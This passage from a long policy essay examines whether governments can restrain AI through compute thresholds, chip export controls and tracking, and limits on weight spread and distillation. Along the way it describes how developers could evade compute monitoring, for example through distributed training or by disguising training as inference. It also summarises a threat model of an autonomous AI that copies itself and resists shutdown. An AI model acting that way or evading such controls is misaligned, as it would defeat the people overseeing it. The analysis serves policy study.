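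Collingridge thought that people could manage the dilemma by preferring decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he recommended keeping several technical options open, so that society never relies on just one. By his test, running a model on the developer's own servers is a much better decision than publishing its weights, because the developer can still switch the model off. This is true even if the developer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

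Croy objects that keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some forecast of the harm. If an open-weight model would be useful to many people and endanger hardly anyone, keeping it closed does more harm than good. He is right that Collingridge's approach still needs predictions, but they don't have to be good ones. As Croy says, knowledge comes gradually. Regulators learned something from the attack on Hugging Face about what swarms of agents can do, but not how the next model will behave. That is enough to justify a temporary rule, though perhaps not a permanent one.

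### The argument from economic temptation

The strongest reason to doubt that any of these precedents applies is that AI may be worth far more than anything people have given up before. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI that can do most human work would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation would block this. Governments would all have to turn down enormous wealth, and possibly a decisive military advantage, for decades.

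Cheating would also take less compute over time. Erdil and Besiroglu think that governments could police training runs of about 10^27 FLOP for some time. But they cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a run of 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the size, would achieve the same result after about 7 to 13 years. Enforcement would then require ever wider surveillance. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it.

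They say history offers little guidance, because few if any technologies could ever have raised output tenfold. Their closest example is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines, workers and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, by which time the government had given up. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself for long. It is weaker evidence on whether countries could agree not to build one, since England was using the machines and had no wish to stop.

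In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will always build a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and that rules can only delay it. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons. They argue that human cloning is not an exception, because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

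Some of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 with the modern way of smelting aluminium. That is a good reason to doubt that one company's restraint can stop an invention, but it doesn't show what happens when a law binds every company. Their nuclear example is also weaker than they suggest, because most of the countries that explored a weapons programme never ended up with usable weapons. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that even if much of technology's path is fixed, people can still influence which technologies arrive first.

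A second reply is that an AI system is valuable only if its owner can control it. Suppose a system would gain its owner 100 if it worked as intended and lose them 300 if it didn't. Above a 25% chance of failure, the owner is better off without it, however large the market. Erdil and Besiroglu partly concede this when they say that large and visible failures might "scare people into action". But the owner has to believe the estimate, and a competitor with a lower estimate will go ahead. The reply also doesn't work for misuse. A model that is very good at breaking into computers can work perfectly for its owner and still be dangerous to everyone else.

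States have also given up weapons they valued. The naval treaties held down battleship building for over a decade, and the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles. But in both cases governments kept other weapons and saved money by complying, whereas a government that gave up advanced AI would lose money. According to a footnote in Coe and Vaynman's article, the powers between the wars could have made limits on armies and air forces easy to check by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, but the cost to their economies might have been too high. That is a closer parallel to a ban on all advanced AI, which would also be easy to check but costly to the economy.

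Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast is about holding back most of AI's economic effect for decades, and they accept that regulation may delay that effect. Developers would have much less reason to evade a rule that only requires tests before release, or only forbids help with biological weapons, because it would leave them most of their revenue.

### Measuring the conditions for AI

Each condition corresponds to something that researchers could measure, at least roughly. The answers may differ from one dangerous capability to another.

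| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| **A chokepoint in a physical input** | The fewest advanced chips that can train a model with the dangerous capability, and the share of such chips that come from a few makers |
| **Few actors able to do the work** | The number of organisations that could train such a model within a year |
| **Visible breaches** | The share of deliberately hidden training runs that inspectors find in trials, how long they take, and whether they can do it without learning the model's design |
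| **Substitutes with most of the benefit** | The share of a model's revenue that its developer would keep after removing the dangerous capability |
| **A penalty larger than the gain** | The chance of detection times the penalty, compared with the extra profit from breaking the rule |
| **A harm the restrained parties fear** | The share of the expected damage that would fall on the developer or its own country |
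| **Action before the capability spreads** | The time between the first model with the capability and the first freely available copy or equivalent, compared with the time it takes to pass and enforce a rule |

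## Can the hardware behind AI be policed?

Chips are the easiest part of a frontier model's inputs for a government to find and count, because they are physical objects, while training methods are ideas and data and weights are files. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes an influential paper by Sastry and colleagues that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". This means that inspectors can find a large cluster, a government can keep chips from a particular buyer, and anyone with the sales records can work out how much computing power a buyer has.

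Barnett notes that the few factories that make high-end AI chips depend in turn on a handful of suppliers for extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds a chip data fast enough to keep it busy. The finished chips are also concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

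These percentages are only partly reassuring, because a hidden project needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the total that is. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would therefore take about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town, so they would be hard to hide in one place.

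### From a reporting duty to a ban

The mildest laws based on a compute threshold require a developer to tell the government about any planned training run above it. A stricter law could require tests, or official approval before training starts. The strictest would forbid the run, and violators could face prison.

Stricter rules need more checking. Regulators can mostly rely on a company's own figures to enforce a reporting duty, backed by audits and whistleblowers, because lying would only save the company some paperwork. Evading a ban might give it a lead over every rival that obeys, so the government would have to know where the chips are and what they are doing.

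Barnett would like monitoring that can tell training from inference without exposing a developer's secrets. People could then keep using existing models, and companies could still train small or narrow ones. Training and inference look different from outside because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while copies of a finished model mostly work separately. But a developer could try to disguise one as the other. If governments did not trust the monitors, Barnett's last resort would be to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they are off, which would also stop every useful service running on them.

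### How fast a threshold wears away

A threshold set in FLOP stays still while training methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous model needs ten times the compute that the threshold allows, and that better methods divide this requirement by *g* every year. After *t* years the model needs 10/*g*^*t* times the threshold. It slips under when *g*^*t* reaches 10, which takes

*t* = 1/log10(*g*) years.

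Estimates of *g* vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives 2.1-fold a year for the same period, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested in different ways on a common scale, gives estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and calls this method "quite unreliable". The fastest central estimate comes from Barnett's own institute, MIRI, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

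| Estimate | Fall in compute needed each year | Time until the model slips under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ***On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*** | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| **Ho and colleagues** | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| ***A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median** | 10-fold | 1 year |
| **MIRI, low** | 16-fold | 10 months |
| **MIRI, high** | 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues focused on pretraining, while MIRI included the later stages in which developers now teach models to reason. MIRI also fitted its trend to the most efficient models at each date, so its estimate reflects how fast the best followers catch up rather than how fast a typical developer improves. Recent models may look more efficient than they are, because developers trained them with popular tests in mind or because the models use more compute for inference. Epoch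 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the gain may come from better training data instead of better algorithms, and that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the improvement it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as compute grows. A hidden project with a few hundred chips would gain much less from them than a frontier developer would. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances also needed experiments with a lot of compute to develop and test. If so, a ban on the biggest runs would also slow the algorithmic research that would otherwise weaken the ban.

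MIRI's rates probably overstate the danger for a capability that nobody has built yet. They apply to developers who are catching up and can copy the leader's published methods or train on its model's outputs. If the law stops the leader, followers lose that help. But even a 3-fold rate would make a fixed threshold outdated quickly by the standards of legislation. At 16-fold a year, seven chips, which fit in a single server, could match the 29,000-chip run after three years.

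A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The compute used for the largest models has been growing about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a threshold that once applied only to frontier models will apply to more and more ordinary ones. The law would then burden developers whose models raise no concern, while missing more efficient models that have the capabilities lawmakers feared but fall below the threshold.

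More efficient methods help the leading developers as well as the followers. Kembery uses Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown's term "access effect" for the way efficiency brings a capability within reach of more people. The three researchers pair it with a performance effect, in which the developers with the most chips use the same improvements to build more capable models. The leaders therefore tend to reach each dangerous capability first. If a leader has 100 times as much compute as a small group, and both have the same methods, the group reaches the leader's present level about four years later if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or 20 months later if it improves 16-fold a year. A threshold aimed at the few largest training runs can still catch the first model with a dangerous capability, and give everyone else that long to prepare for small groups to match it.

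### Many sites, and longer thinking

Thresholds are easiest to enforce when a large run needs a large building. Chips that train a model together normally share their corrections after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train for many steps before sharing its results, so the sites can be far apart. This distributed training doesn't reduce the total compute much, if at all, but no single site has to be large. Barnett points out that frontier developers keep publishing research on the technique.

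He suggests increasingly intrusive responses. A government could cap the total memory of any unmonitored cluster, or extend monitoring to smaller clusters. It could ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that such training produces, though a skilled developer might hide it. He then suggests using intelligence agencies.

A law that counts only training compute misses gains from longer inference, like those of OpenAI's o1. Barnett argues that this matters less if a model needs a huge amount of inference to become dangerous, because only large clusters could supply that much, and a strict regime would already be monitoring them. A regulator could also require each model to be tested with as much inference as a determined user could afford, but that would not help with models below the threshold, which nobody has to test.

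### Chip export controls as a trial

No government has tried to enforce a ban on large training runs. But the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022, and that effort is the best available test of whether a government can control chips after a company has sold them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the AI compute there. The true figure could plausibly be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first collected cases from indictments and news reports, which allege nearly 300,000 H100s' worth, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving about 530,000. The second multiplied the apparent number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, giving about 700,000.

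Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the total at about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s through 2025. This agreement counts for less because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also found signs in Chinese government records that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching universities and research institutions.

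Anyone with 660,000 H100s in one place could carry out more than 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Many of the known sales were of a few hundred chips or fewer, too few for a frontier run. But two of the alleged cases involve tens of thousands of chips each, so a government enforcing a training ban couldn't treat smuggling as a minor problem.

The chips are hard to track because Nvidia rarely sells them to the people who use them. It sells to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, which may resell them. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export rules but can see very little after the first sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were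 smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He also said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), and he blamed "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

### What the controls did to Chinese developers

Even with the smuggling, China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mostly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* attributes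 the memory shortage partly to separate controls on chipmaking tools, which are harder to smuggle than chips because they are large, complex machines from very few suppliers.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a sense of what China can build on its own. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. By the arithmetic above, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just over a month. Epoch AI measured the site partly from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, so outsiders can at least find a large data centre in a country that won't let them in.

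The chip shortage held back Chinese models much less than it did Chinese data centres. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that they would match American models within the year, while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. Limiting a country's chips does more to restrict how many models it can train and how many copies it can run than to stop it from training one good model. This makes chip limits useful against an economic or military rival, but much less useful against a capability that would be dangerous even in a single copy.

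Opponents say the export controls also helped China build its own chip industry. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman, compares the controls with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning, and a Chinese supply chain outside American control would make any later tracking of chips much harder. But the growth in shipments isn't proof that the controls caused it, because China has itself restricted imports of some Nvidia chips, which also pushes customers towards Huawei.

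### What Washington chose to allow

Chinese companies could get advanced chips legally as well as through smuggling. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell them the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review such sales case by case instead of presuming they should be refused, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new policy could allow exports of up to a million chips.

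By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. If most were H200s, their combined computing power would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 sales to China. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

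Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether the ban covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese customer. Earlier official guidance had treated rented computing as a service outside the export rules. Data centres then multiplied in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this rented compute because most of it was legal.

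The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but did not announce a replacement, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The replacement came in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the government may be split, because the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule.

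The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, which would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that data centres sharing work count as one, which partly deals with distributed training. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and data centres already renting out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

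The rule also has weaknesses. It drops the Diffusion Rule's control on exports of advanced model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. The Commerce Department had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill, and a company challenging the rule in court could cite this to argue that the department lacks that power. A customer's stated identity also does not always reveal who is using the chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that restricted Nvidia chips had recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

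The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows failures of both tracking and enforcement. Bloomberg, cited by Epoch AI, found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia suspended shipments after Megaspeed refused to let its inspectors open some boxes. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

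Counting the chips exposed the discrepancy, but officials were slow to act on it. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. It did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, after reports that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive who had had a relationship with Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

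Smuggling succeeded mostly because the government had no reliable way to see where a chip went after its first sale. But the government chose to grant the H200 approvals, leave renting open for three years and delay over Megaspeed. A determined government could therefore do more with the same tools than the record suggests. Politics still can't be set aside altogether, because any limit on AI will cost some very rich companies money, and they will lobby against it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to drop an earlier chip bill from the annual defence legislation.

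In 2026 Congress came closer to acting. The Senate's version of the defence bill already included three measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed to keep them. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would press allies to join tighter controls on chipmaking tools. The AI Overwatch Act would limit remote access to advanced chips and block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation beyond the H200. The block would last at least 18 months according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, while Lau and colleagues describe a draft that made it permanent. As of 4 December Congress had neither published the final text nor passed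 it.

### Which countermeasures are ready

Barnett thinks tracking newly made chips would be the easiest place to start, because so few factories make them. A government could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre. This is practical because production is concentrated, so he also wants to stop chipmaking tools from spreading to countries that are unlikely to accept monitoring later. To keep the chips themselves concentrated, he would have small customers rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying their own.

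Location checks could show whether a chip stays where its buyer said it would. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 km away. A chip that had been moved from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km, couldn't reply to a server in Singapore in under 25 milliseconds. Barnett says the check would have to run all the time, and the chip would have to stop working if the check failed. Otherwise an owner could turn the check off.

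The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted in Townhall, has called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection became harder to defend on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits. But software that a willing customer installs is much easier to build than a lock that a hostile state can't break. Barnett says the hardware for monitoring what chips are doing is still at the stage of prototypes and demonstrations.

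None of this covers the chips that smugglers have already moved. They will wear out, and newer chips will outperform them, but better training methods make the old ones more useful in the meantime.

Lowering the threshold as methods improve needs no new technology. A law could do it automatically, for example by dividing the threshold by three every year, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise it but not lower it. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, five such cuts would bring it to about 4 × 10^23, which 120 H100s could reach in 100 days. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and small companies as well as a few giant data centres. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably stop being feasible eventually if efficiency kept improving, for instance once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He therefore expects any restraint lasting more than a few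 months to need the limits on research in his plan.

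## Can a capability be called back once it has spread?

Chip controls can keep a company from training a model, but they don't remove a model that people already have. Opponents of regulation often say it is too late to contain AI capabilities. Whether they are right depends on what has spread, which could be a model's full weights, a collection of its answers, a method, or just the news that something is possible. These spread at different speeds, and a government can do more about some than others.

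### Weights that anyone can copy

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everything the model can do spreads at once. A leading open-weight model is about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a gigabit connection. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, choose who has access, or withdraw the model.

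Restricting access did little to contain LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but about a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta got some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. By mid-March a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had turned it into a chatbot for less than $600 by training it on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. In July Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to use. No disaster followed, but LLaMA was a weak model by later standards, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly a leaked model can spread than of whether a leak would cause harm.

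A thief gets the same file as a downloader but may keep it private. In October 2022 hackers broke into the startup NovelAI, and its image models soon appeared online. Mistral shared a model with a customer, and in January 2024 one of the customer's employees leaked it. But a spy agency that stole a frontier model would probably not publish it. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further while only a limited group has them, but would find it extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

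Most people who obtain a model's weights can't train its successor, because that takes far more chips than they have. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, recalls that in 2016 he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, which would have let anyone with a copy run a frontier laboratory. Since training depends on chips, a government can still restrict the next model after the current one has spread. A model that could do AI research by itself would be an exception, because its new owners could use it to find better training methods.

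### Answers, methods and rediscovery

Distillation spreads only part of a model's ability, but it doesn't require a leak. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a typical account might not have looked unusual. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

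A later accusation is harder to judge. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. The head of the White House science office accused the company of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable 5 but gave the public no proof, according to the blogger ignacyr. Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train such a model. This is a good argument against K3 being mostly a copy, but a weaker one against Moonshot having used Fable 5's outputs in a late stage of training, which needs much less data.

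Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Many followers are about tenfold behind in compute. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller models using around 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science on which guessing would score 25%. Distilled models scored 62.1% with 32 billion weights, 49.1% with 7 billion, and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. However, distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

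A developer can't retrieve the answers a rival has already saved, even by closing the rival's accounts and keeping its own best models off the market. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest legal claim in most cases (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). But a contract doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it, such as a company that gets the answers from a third party.

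A published method spreads as fast as people can read about it, and nobody can withdraw it, though using it still takes chips, data and skilled staff. Other developers can sometimes reproduce a capability without a published method. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, several other laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

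Neither example is a completely independent discovery, because the followers knew the goal was reachable. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible. A laboratory that announces a breakthrough shows other teams that it can be done, even if it keeps the weights and method secret. Fully independent discovery is usually slower, because each team has to find out for itself which ideas fail, but stopping it would require limits on every team with enough chips to try.

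### How far behind open models are

Several groups have measured how long it takes for open-weight models to match the best closed ones.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI's index of general ability** | The best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| **AISI's short hacking tasks** | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| **AISI's simulated network attacks** | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
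| **Epoch AI's index of hacking ability** | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For the first row, Epoch AI combined scores from many tests into one index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. It compared the models on many random resamplings of the test scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous to open models, and requiring the open model's main score to be higher raises the average lag from four months to six. Even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests that their makers can't practise for, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

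AISI measured hacking in two ways. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, but on the network attack it only matched one from almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has only a few simulated networks, which also have no defenders. In 2025, its internal tests found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

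AISI cautions that the shorter lag may not last. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed unusually large gains in hacking ability in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before then. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The later estimate in the table, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, also suggests a somewhat longer lag, though Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

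A model that is months behind can still do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models also matter because they can cost less to run. One run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

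### Would slowing the leaders slow the followers?

Suppose that open-weight developers are six months behind the leaders, that a dangerous capability is another six months ahead of the leaders, and that a law stops the leaders where they are. If the followers don't need the leaders' help, they will publish a model with the capability in twelve months, just as they would have without the law. The law keeps everyone from having the capability for the last six of those months, but it also keeps defenders from using a closed model during that time to prepare for the open one. AISI values the lag between closed and open models partly because it gives defenders this time to prepare.

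Now suppose that the followers move at half speed when they have nothing newer to copy. They still catch up with the leaders' current models in six months, because those models are on sale and the followers can copy their answers. The next six months' worth of progress takes them a year. The capability therefore arrives after eighteen months, so the law has delayed the open version by six months and kept the closed one from appearing.

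The evidence on copying suggests that followers depend on the leaders to some extent. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from the developers with the most compute. But DeepSeek has produced its own methods too, and a follower that acquired more chips would need less help. So a rule that binds only the leaders should delay the followers, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

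The leaders could also finish a model and keep it off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos for several months. Followers couldn't distill the model without access to it. Vetted defenders could still use it, so they wouldn't lose preparation time, but someone could steal the weights.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

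| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Developers evade chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production | |
| **Training thresholds** | | Developers spread training across many sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer inference make thresholds less useful |
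| **Dangerous models** | | | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an autonomous model |
| **Politics** | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody deters violations | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder | |

Barnett based the grades on his own judgement rather than measurement. Their pattern is sensible, because governments can change a policy or catch someone cheating but can't make people forget a better algorithm. He also marks which pathways can cause others. Eight of the fifteen can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, which is why he most wants governments to prevent that development.

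He considers that step almost impossible to reverse, even if the developer never releases the model, because the developer couldn't prove that it had deleted the weights. Ordinary training places copies on many chips and saves earlier versions along the way. Tamper-proof records might account for all of these, but someone could still extract the weights by measuring the physical signals that the chips give off. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider because it has the hardware. Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching workers cut it up, but watching someone delete a file doesn't rule out other copies.

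The difficulty of proving that no copies of a model remain is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a domestic law. A national regulator with on-site inspectors and the power to send executives to prison may accept less than proof. Rival states have sometimes accepted less too, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 missile treaty. But a single copy of a sufficiently dangerous model could matter a great deal, unlike one hidden missile among thousands.

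The release of an autonomous model is the most extreme of the fifteen. Barnett means a system that can obtain computers, copy itself to them and adapt when people try to shut it down. He cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and he says even these measures might not be enough.

Some of Barnett's other pathways would take effect gradually. If businesses, armies and individuals come to rely on AI, voters may resist any limit on it, and investors who have paid for data centres will expect progress to continue. Enforcing restrictions on research would require a way to check what scientists are working on, and he suggests regular interviews. He thinks it helps that few people can advance the frontier, since a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.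 That advantage would disappear if AI systems did the research.

Barnett admits that nobody can say when it will be too late to act. No one knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict a model's abilities before it is trained, or how to test whether a model could set off dangerous AI research by itself. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. This is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden, but a weaker one for more burdensome measures, because if nobody knows when it will be too late, nobody can show that the moment is close or that it hasn't already passed. The lighter precautions include recording where chips go and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. Barnett's institute, MIRI, favours a halt to frontier development, and his estimate of the danger is higher than many researchers would accept.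 Readers who doubt that estimate can still agree with him that files and algorithms are hard to take back.

### Making open weights safer before release

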